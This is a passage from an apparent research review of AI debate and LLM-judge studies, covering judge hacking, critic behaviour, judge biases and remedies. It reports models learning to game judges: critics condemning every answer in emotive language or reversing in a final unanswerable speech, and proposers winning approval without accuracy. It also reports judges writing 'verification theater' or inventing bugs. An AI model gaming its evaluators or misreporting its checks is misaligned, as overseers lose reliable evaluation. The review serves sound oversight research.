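Kenton and colleagues tried several alternatives to debate. In one, the judge saw two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one. They expected the judge to use a correct solution to spot an incorrect one, but Alice learned to hack this judge even faster. When both solutions are right or both are wrong, the judge must still reward one, so its choice depends on something other than the final answer. Making Alice number her steps and keep each one short also failed, with a lower peak and a faster decline.

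In further preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's results appear to contradict this, since an ordinary critic was about as useful as an optimised one. The length of the optimisation may explain the difference. Selection gives a solver one chance to pick an answer that survives a critic's objections, while training gives it many chances to learn what that critic misses. If so, a critic that is good enough for selection may still fail during training.

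The judge may also limit what a good critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues first used the true answers to train Bob to say whether a fixed Alice was right, and Bob learned to do this fairly well. When they instead rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, Bob improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's responses were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its first assessment. If it rarely changed its assessment, its prior belief would make it resist true critiques as well as false ones.

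Another of their results suggests why optimisation finds style cues so readily. When Alice trained on the true answers, her reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When she trained on the judge's verdicts, this gap was much smaller. The contrast between the two gaps grew when they cut the training data to a fifth. Ways of persuading the judge tend to work across problems, whereas a piece of mathematics may help with only a few.

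### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which critics had no such word limits. Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticised solutions to mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The proposals' accuracy rose more during training than it did without a critic. But in the version with a rebuttal and a closing speech by the critic, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps.

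The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it could find an error. In the longer version, it often approved the solution at first and turned against it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The team saw the same tendency with a stronger judge, though it developed more slowly.

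It may seem odd that the proposals improved while the judge got worse, but training depends only on whether right answers earn more than wrong ones. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution, and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A proposer that is right with probability *p* then has an expected reward of

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*).

Becoming more accurate raises the reward as long as *a* is greater than *b*. In an invented example, 80% of the proposals are correct.

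| Critic | Accepts correct (*a*) | Accepts wrong (*b*) | Judge's accuracy | Gain from being right (*a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the tactic | 90% | 30% | 86% | 0.60 |
| After learning it | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 |

The judge is now right less than half the time, but a correct solution is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average, so it doesn't matter that most attempts lose. If the solutions improve until 90% are correct, the judge's accuracy drops further, to 36.5%, because there are more correct solutions for it to reject.

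This works only while *a* and *b* differ. If the critic wins every debate, both are zero and the proposer learns nothing about mathematics from the verdicts. Bob came close to winning every debate when he had no word limit, which may be why Alice's accuracy collapsed. An unopposed proposer can also remove the difference, by raising *b* until the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

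The two experiments differ in other ways. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and that the team capped each response at 768 tokens (word fragments). The team also ran each protocol only once for its main comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Approval without accuracy

A proposer can also win more approval without becoming more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics against their own verdicts, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The gap between approval and accuracy reached 74 points, out of a maximum of 80 at that level of accuracy.

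Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied the same problem with separate, fixed judges. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in twelve pairings with judges of different sizes and families. There was no critic. The judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no without reasoning first.

Approval rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose by no more than four percentage points on average in any pairing, and in most pairings it had fallen by the end. The table gives percentages for the smaller model before training and after 150 steps. The last column, the fooled fraction, measures how vulnerable the judge became.

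| Judge | Initial AUROC | Approval | Accuracy | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 0.98 |

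If the judge accepts a share *f*₀ of wrong answers before training and *f* late in training, the fooled fraction is

(*f* − *f*₀)/(1 − *f*₀).

Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47% of wrong answers, up from 16%. The share it rejected therefore fell from 84% to 53%, a relative drop of 37%.

Across all twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training tended to be fooled less. The Spearman rank correlation between initial AUROC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), though the true uncertainty is larger because the pairings share judges and models. Initial AUROC is also an imperfect guide, since Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B started out almost equal and ended up 18 points apart. Wang adds that other researchers found accurate mathematics verifiers can still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning, so the correlation may not hold for trained judges.

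Kenton and colleagues describe hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang tested whether this gap in ability determines how soon a model fools its judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a larger disadvantage against the 3-billion Qwen judge than the 1.5-billion model had against the 7-billion one, yet it fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. But only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about the situation Kenton and colleagues studied.

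Wang's models did not become more accurate when they were rewarded according to the judge's verdicts. When Wang rewarded them for correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one had no clear gain. The judge's verdicts can therefore explain the lack of progress only in the larger model.

Wang also found that accuracy can appear to improve during training when it hasn't. With the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the smaller model's randomly sampled answers to the training problems went from 23% to 47% correct, but its most likely answers to held-out problems hardly improved. In the pairings Wang checked, training had mostly made the random samples more like the model's most likely answer. Other experiments that score sampled answers may likewise overstate how much a model has learned.

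### Wrong answers that need no style cue

In eleven of the twelve pairings, the wrong answers from Wang's models that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, for example 124 tokens against 146 with the Qwen2.5-3B judge. In the twelfth they were about as long, at 186 tokens against 183. If the models had been exploiting a preference for length, the accepted answers should have been longer.

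Most of them were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. Of 220 accepted answers that the scoring program had marked as wrong, 127 used a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. One solution correctly works out that three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave it 0.82 out of 1.

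A judge that accepts this solution has missed a plausible error. Shortening the text or softening its tone would not correct the sum, so a fix that targets style might not help.

Style may still have played some part. Wang compared lengths but did not rewrite the accepted answers in a different tone to see whether the judge would then reject them. Some models trained against the Llama-3.2-3B judge also began presenting their final answer in a format common in Llama's own writing, while all eight runs against the Qwen2.5-3B judge kept the original format. Nobody has shown that the new format raised the scores, but a style preference would produce this kind of change.

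Wrong answers that exploit a quirk of one judge should not fool others, so testing the same answers on other judges gives further evidence. Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama, while those that fooled the larger ones partly worked. The wrong answers in Zhou's study fooled other judges more widely, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them.

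## Evidence from the judge's written reasoning and internal activity

A verdict doesn't show how the judge reached it. A judge that accepts a wrong sum may have skipped the addition, made a mistake in it, or copied a debater's answer. Researchers can look for the cause in the reasons the judge writes or in the numbers it computes internally while it reads.

### When a critic helped the judge

Elasky and colleagues used verdicts and written reasons to study when a critic helps a weaker judge. In their debates, a proposer answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, argued for or against the answer. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The judge could always see the full problem and answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

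They scored judges by macro-F1, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, does not flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", let *H* be the number of times the judge gave it rightly, and let *E* be the judge's total number of errors. Then

F1 = 2*H*/(2*H* + *E*),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

For example, in one pair of models, the proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 74 of every 100 programming problems (counts are rounded). After consultancy, the judge accepted 16 of the 26 wrong answers and rejected 4 of the right ones. That makes 20 errors, so F1 is 140/160 = 0.88 for "correct" and 20/40 = 0.50 for "incorrect", and macro-F1 is 0.69. After a debate, the judge accepted 9 wrong answers and rejected 3 right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.83. A judge that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1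 of 0.43.

The table shows all five pairs. The last column gives the wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of all answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 |
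| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs. In the last two, any gain was probably smaller than four points. The two logic results are less precise than the code results because they come from 120 puzzles, compared with 976 programming problems.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

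Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can classify answers as right or wrong better than the judge can from the answer alone, and when the judge checks the critic's objection. In the pairs that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise and weigh the objection without testing it.

In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that gap, a common reason for using critics, cannot explain the results. A better explanation is the critic's advantage over the judge, which was close to zero for Qwen3-4B and slightly negative for gpt-oss-20B.

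Results from changing the judge support the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. The score after debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3. Debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. The judge was originally prompted to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing input. Without those instructions, the smaller judge did better after consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.

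To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' written reasons and answer a fixed list of questions, including whether the judge derived anything itself and whether it relied on what the participants said. They counted a verdict as verified if the judge had done some work of its own, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that met this standard.

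| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Opus 4.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

Adding a critic lowered gpt-oss-20B's rate by 51 points in both comparisons. Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 36 points when it saw only the critic's opening and by 14 points in full debates. The 14-point drop could be due to chance, since each figure for the code judges comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points.

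No person checked the reviewer's labels. The reviewer also belonged to the same model family as Opus 4.5, the judge with the highest rates. If the reviewer was too generous to every judge, the rates in the first three rows could be too high, but this would not create the large drops in the last two.

The reviewer also classified the judges' mistakes. On the logic puzzles, at least 89% of the wrong answers that judges accepted involved what Elasky and colleagues call frame inheritance, in which the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked that the answer followed it, but not whether the rule fitted the puzzle. gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B mostly accepted wrong programs by restating what a participant had said. When judges rejected right answers, they usually reached the mistake through their own reasoning, for instance by deriving a slightly wrong rule.

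### One critique as testimony and as a claim

In one programming problem, the proposer's program set *m* to 1, doubled it while it was smaller than the input *n*, and printed 4 × *m*. The critic objected that the program prints 0 for *n* = 0, where the right answer is 1.

The judge, gpt-oss-20B, never traced the program for this input. In its table of test cases, the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special rule that makes the program print 1, but the program contains no such rule. The judge declared the critic wrong and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

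Checking the objection takes three steps. The program starts with *m* = 1, skips the doubling because 1 is not smaller than 0, and prints 4 × 1 = 4. The right answer is 1, so the program fails, even though the critic mistakenly said it prints 0. A judge that only weighs credibility might distrust the critic because of that mistake and miss the program's error.

Qwen3.5-35B did check a critique in another debate. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, and the program allowed values of *s* as low as *n*. When the judge saw only the answer, it worked through the sample inputs, checked a list of properties and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this limit itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. It changed its verdict because the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 =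 5, so the program should have rejected that input.

The objection gave the judge a small calculation it could do, which is how debate was meant to work in the original proposal. But written reasoning can look like verification without testing anything that matters. The judge's first response also contained a neat list of checks, and the reviewer called it "verification theater".

### Checking or copying

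Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. The first condition would be enough for a judge that ignores the arguments and always copies the critic's stance. Such a judge would score exactly as well as the critic, so debate would help it whenever the critic is the better classifier.

The scores are consistent with the judge copying the critic. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic's error counts correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.86. With access to the critic, both judges that Elasky and colleagues used scored between 0.83 and 0.85 with either of the two prompts.

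Copying could also explain why gpt-oss-20B checked far less in debates without becoming less accurate. Its macro-F1 was 0.78 after consultancy and 0.79 after debate. If it replaced its own checks with the opinion of a critic about as good as itself, its score should hardly change. A drop in written checking is therefore an unreliable sign that a judge is getting worse. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment wrote shorter evaluations as it became less reliable, but gpt-oss-20B largely stopped writing checks in debates and was still about as accurate.

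Verdict counts cannot show whether judges in the successful pairs checked the critic's claims, so the written reasons are the main evidence that they did. But a judge might side with the critic first and then write a check to support that choice. Researchers could test this by repairing the faulty program and showing the judge the same critique again. If the judge checks the claim, it should now accept the program instead of copying the critic and rejecting it again.

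Testing a much better critic with a judge that rarely checks would separate the two conditions. Debate should help this judge if copying is enough, but not if checking is necessary, as Elasky and colleagues argue. They also note that the successful pairs were the most capable, so some broader difference in ability may explain both the checking and the gains.

Models can also invent the checks they report. In one debate, both participants correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it, citing a bug that the program explicitly guards against. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different results, both wrong. The original prompt told the judge to verify the program independently, which may have encouraged it to invent a fault.

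Pilot debates on mathematics had a related problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published in the preceding few months. Something other than the written steps produced those answers, and a judge's verdict could likewise come from something other than its written reasoning.

These results don't show how much style influenced the judges. A confident tone could sway a judge that does not check, but Elasky and colleagues did not rewrite the critiques to test whether tone or length changed the verdict.

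### Confidence and graded reasoning

If reading a judge's reasons is unreliable, a numerical measure of the debaters' reasoning might help. *The Confident Liar* set out to test whether the debaters' token-level confidence and another model's grades for their reasoning predict correct final answers. The paper describes tests on mathematics, factual questions and essay scoring, but it gives results only for essay scoring and does not report whether either measure predicts a correct final score.

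In the paper, GPT-4o-mini argued for and against an essay's quality, and GPT-5-mini graded the arguments on how well they followed instructions, justified their claims and used evidence. Confidence correlated weakly with these grades, averaging 0.335 for the Constructor, which made the supportive case, and 0.177 for the Auditor, which criticised the essay. The grades could themselves reward style.

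Even these correlations are probably too high, because they come from the confidence measure that worked best out of many, and the best measure was not always the same. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for two sets of essays. For the supportive side, the best predictor of the overall grade was the median confidence over the whole response in one set and the spread of confidence over the first three tokens in the other. The figure of 0.804 for detecting seriously flawed reasoning is the average of 0.849 and 0.759, which came from two different measures. A single measure chosen in advance would probably do worse.

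Keramati and colleagues do not compare the debates' final scores with the essays' human scores, although the human scores are available. Raw confidence would be a poor way to pick a winner. The Constructor, which has the supportive role, had token probabilities about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's through most of the response, so picking the more confident side would tend to favour the Constructor whether or not it was right.

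### Comparing activity inside the judge

Researchers can also compare the judge's internal activity before and after an edit. A language model processes text in layers, and its internal activity is the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this with judges that scored single answers from 1 to 10. They studied seven biases, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, and had people confirm that most of the edits did not noticeably change the quality of the answers. The table shows how much each version changed Llama-3.1-8B's average score, which was 5.84 without edits.

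| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model named as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Other reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Claims about revision | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Author's identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |

The largest drop came from a note that most earlier reviewers disliked the answer. This note is also testimony, and it affected the judge's score even though the judge could read the whole answer. Notes reporting favourable reviews lowered the score too, so the judge was not simply adopting the majority's opinion.

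Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and two other models whose internal activity they could inspect. They recorded the activity at the last token before the score as a list of numbers, *h*₀ for the original answer and *h*₁ for the edited one. The difference *h*₁ − *h*₀ is the effect of the edit. They looked for a direction shared by these differences, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

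They estimated the direction in six ways, three by summarising the differences and three by finding the boundary between the activity for unedited answers and the activity for strongly affected ones. Methods of the same kind agreed closely, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Similarity between the two kinds was only 0.55 to 0.65, which is an angle of roughly 50 to 57 degrees. That is much closer than chance, but the methods found related directions rather than a single one.

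A program could use the judge's internal activity to tell unedited answers from unfavourably edited ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.97. Predicting which edits would lower the score was harder. On three benchmarks not used in training, the AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. The activity therefore often reflects a cue that does not change the score, so finding a trace of a cue there is not enough to show that the judge used it.

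### Changing the activity

Xu and colleagues therefore changed the activity directly. If *v* is the direction for a bias and α sets the strength of the change, they replaced *h* in one layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

and let the remaining layers run as usual. With a positive α, they tried to make the judge treat an unedited answer as if it had the cue. With a negative α, they tried to remove the cue's effect from an edited answer.

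Adding the direction for reviewers' disapproval to the judge's internal activity moved the scores of unedited answers by 3.43 points on average, more than the note itself had. Subtracting a direction removed between 52% and 62% of the effect for the three biases in the main comparison, while rewriting the text to counteract the cue removed only 9% to 15%.

A large enough change to a model's activity might disturb its scores whatever the direction of the change. To test this, Xu and colleagues made equally large changes in random directions, and then used the directions they had found for other biases. The table shows how many points the scores moved on average.

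| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Directions for other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Claims about revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had little effect, so the size of the change cannot explain the result. The directions for other cues had about 40 to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction. They should have worked as well as the cue's own direction if all the biases used one mechanism, and no better than random ones if the mechanisms were entirely separate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases' internal representations are partly shared and partly specific to each bias. A correction designed for one cue may therefore only partly work on another.

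It is less clear what the shared part represents. Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from edits that changed the score by at least two points. All four cues in the table lowered the score, so their directions may share a general tendency to score answers lower. None of the swapped directions came from answers that lost points for a real mistake. If a direction estimated from real mistakes worked as well as the swapped ones, the shared part would have more to do with low scores than with bias.

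The intervention also shows only that changing the activity in this way can change the score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may normally respond to the cue through a different mechanism. Some of the changes had unwanted effects too. After the change targeting reviewers' disapproval, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with the original ones, so the judge no longer ranked the answers in the same order.

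These judges scored one answer at a time and, in the main experiments, wrote no reasons. A debate judge reads two sides and may reason at length before its verdict, so a direction measured at the last token could reflect a decision it has already written down. Researchers would have to intervene while the judge is reading the speeches, then check whether it still notices a false claim after it stops responding to the cue.

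## Trials of methods that reduce reliance on style

Subtracting a bias direction from a judge's activations weakened the bias, but it also changed how the judge ranked the answers. Other remedies can have similar side effects, so a trial has to measure whether a remedy makes the judge less sensitive to style without making it less sensitive to truth. Word limits and rebuttals change the debate, and juries change the panel. Developers can also change only the judge's prompt or training.

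### Swapping the order

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this and seven other remedies against a plain prompt, using five language models from 2024 and 2025. In the order swap, a verdict counts only if the judge gives it both times; otherwise the result is a tie. In another remedy, the judge reasons step by step before deciding. A combined remedy adds to this the order swap and five criteria for the judge to score.

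Soumik tested the judges on two sets of answer pairs. For the 400 pairs sampled from MT-Bench, people chose which of two chatbot answers they preferred, and called 24% of the pairs a tie. In each of the 200 pairs from LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows the change in accuracy from the plain prompt, in percentage points.

| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: swap | Step by step | Combined |
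|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

The swap lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, and the drops for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remain significant after correction for the number of tests. There was hardly any position bias to remove, since no judge favoured one position by more than four percentage points when given two identical answers.

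A judge with no overall preference for either position can still be inconsistent. Suppose it compares 100 pairs of answers, picking the right answer in both orders for 62 pairs and the wrong answer in both orders for 16. For the other 22, its verdict depends on the order. If it sees each pair once, in a random order, it gets about half of those 22 right and scores 73%. Testing both orders turns all 22 into ties, which count as wrong when one answer is better, so the score falls to 62%. This is close to GPT-4o's fall on LLMBar, from 73.4% to 62.3%.

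On MT-Bench, where a tie can be the right verdict, the swap raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, close to the 24% in the human labels. Some of the gains on this benchmark may come from calling more ties rather than from comparing the answers better.

The swap would also do less harm in training than the drop on LLMBar suggests. If a tie gives each debater half a point, a debater defending the truth in the example averages 0.62 + 0.22/2 = 0.73, the same as without the swap. But the swap does little about cues other than position, such as length, because the longer speech is longer in both orders.

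### Reasoning step by step

Soumik made 20 comparisons on MT-Bench, so about one would look significant by chance even if no remedy worked. Five gains passed the usual threshold for significance. Three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons: both of Claude's larger gains and the combined prompt's gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a second statistical test, only the two gains from the combined prompt remained significant.

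Even a real gain on MT-Bench may not carry over to questions with a right answer. The combined prompt brought Llama's verdicts closer to human preferences on MT-Bench but made them much less accurate on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning did not lower any judge's accuracy on either set.

To measure style bias directly, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content in plain prose and again with formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. The score was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

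It did not do the same for length. The next table shows the judge's preference for the longer answer in 50 pairs where the extra text was mostly filler. As a check on content, the last two columns show how often the judge preferred a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Preference for length: plain prompt | Step by step | Chose complete answer: plain prompt | Step by step |
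|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% | 96% |

With the plain prompt, Claude slightly preferred shorter answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and the other three judges preferred longer ones. A correction that penalised length for every judge would therefore make Claude worse. Reasoning step by step moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, GPT-4o the most. The content check is easy and covers only 25 pairs, so the small changes in its results mean little.

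### Warnings and self-critique

A more direct approach is to tell the judge which bias to avoid. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested this on three newer models and seven biases, with 500 items for each. In the first condition, the prompt named and described the bias. In the second, called self-critique, the judge reviewed its first verdict for the named bias and then decided again. In the third, the review came from an outside detector, a small model that other researchers had trained to recognise four of the seven biases.

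The table shows percentage accuracy for two biases the detector had not trained on. In the first three rows, wrong answers included invented citations and correct answers sounded casual. In the last three, wrong answers sounded certain and correct ones were hedged.

| Cue on the wrong answer | Judge | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Outside detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
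| Citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 91.6 |

Self-critique improved judges' performance in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, across seven biases. The detector made judges worse in five of the nine combinations involving biases it had not been trained on. Warnings did little to reduce length bias. Gemma's accuracy on the length test was 76.4% with neither method, 75.4% with a warning and 91.6% with self-critique.

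Warnings worked better than self-critique against citations. With the plain prompt, Claude made 106 errors on that test. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-critique corrected 28. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude chose the answer that cited the paper as evidence that vaccines cause autism. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer addressed the question. It treated the error as irrelevant because its task was to look for bias.

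A developer often won't know which bias to name. The researchers tested this case only on Claude, asking it to look for "any systematic bias". They conclude that this general critique works nearly as well as a specific one, and it did for position and emotional tone. On the length test, however, it raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the critique named the bias. On the citation test, the general critique raised accuracy by 2.0 points and the specific one by 5.6. A third version, which listed all seven biases, did better than the general critique on both tests, but its list included the bias being tested.

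The tests of citations, confidence and formatting always put the cue on the wrong answer, so they can't show whether a warned judge ignores the cue, as instructed, or has come to distrust it. Telling these apart would require a second test with the cue on the correct answer, like the one Lukassen and colleagues ran.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can train a judge on examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) did this for natural language inference. People revised either the premise or the hypothesis just enough to change the correct label, leaving the other sentence unchanged, and the model trained on both the originals and the revisions. If a pair of examples has the same hypothesis but one is labeled "entailment" and the other "contradiction", the model can't infer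 the label from the hypothesis alone. The debates about 91 and 97 form such a pair.

A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 69% after training on ordinary data and 44% after training on the mixture. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of models that saw both sentences.

| Training data | Original test items | Revised test items |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 1,700 originals and 6,600 revisions | 73.5 | 67.1 |
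| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 64.3 |

The model trained on a mixture of original and revised items did better on revised items than a model trained on sixty times as many originals. On original items, it scored four points lower than a model trained on the same number of originals. That drop is expected if the model no longer relies on a cue that still works on original items. Some of the gain on revised items may also come from learning how people revise sentences.

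Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, adapted the idea to reward models without editing any text. They placed answers to one question under another. An answer written for the question beats one written for a different question, and two answers written for different questions tie. A long answer with bold type may have won under its own question, but it loses or ties under another, so its format stops predicting the winner.

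Adding these examples raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code. The added examples also teach a model to check whether an answer is relevant rather than correct, and both sides of a debate are usually relevant.

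Srivastava and colleagues address this in a method called Crome by adding edits to the content. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The method then places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the training error for a tie is

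−½[ln σ(*d*) + ln σ(−*d*)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The content edits therefore train for the truth test, and the ties train for the style test.

Crome does not rely on paraphrases as examples of pure style changes, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content too. The next table gives results from one of the paper's comparisons, in per cent. The last column uses RewardBench items altered by rewording, irrelevant text or other changes that preserve the meaning.

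| Reward model | RewardBench | Reasoning questions only | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 87.4 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 91.1 | 67.9 |

Crome is the most accurate in every column. But the gap between original and altered items is about 21 points for the ordinary model, 18 for RRM and 17 for Crome, so most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from better judgement in general, and only a little from lower sensitivity to surface changes. Crome still meets the standard better than the bias-aware training of Zhou and colleagues, whose judges became less sensitive to cues but seemed to learn to distrust them.

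### How one cue replaces another

Removing one cue can leave a judge relying on another. In an extension of the earlier example, a judge has three signals, each independent of the others given the truth. Its reading of the arguments favours the true side in 60% of debates, confident tone does so in 70%, and length does so in 80%.

| Signal | Favours the true side | Log-odds before balancing | Log-odds after balancing length |
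|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Tone | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Length | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |

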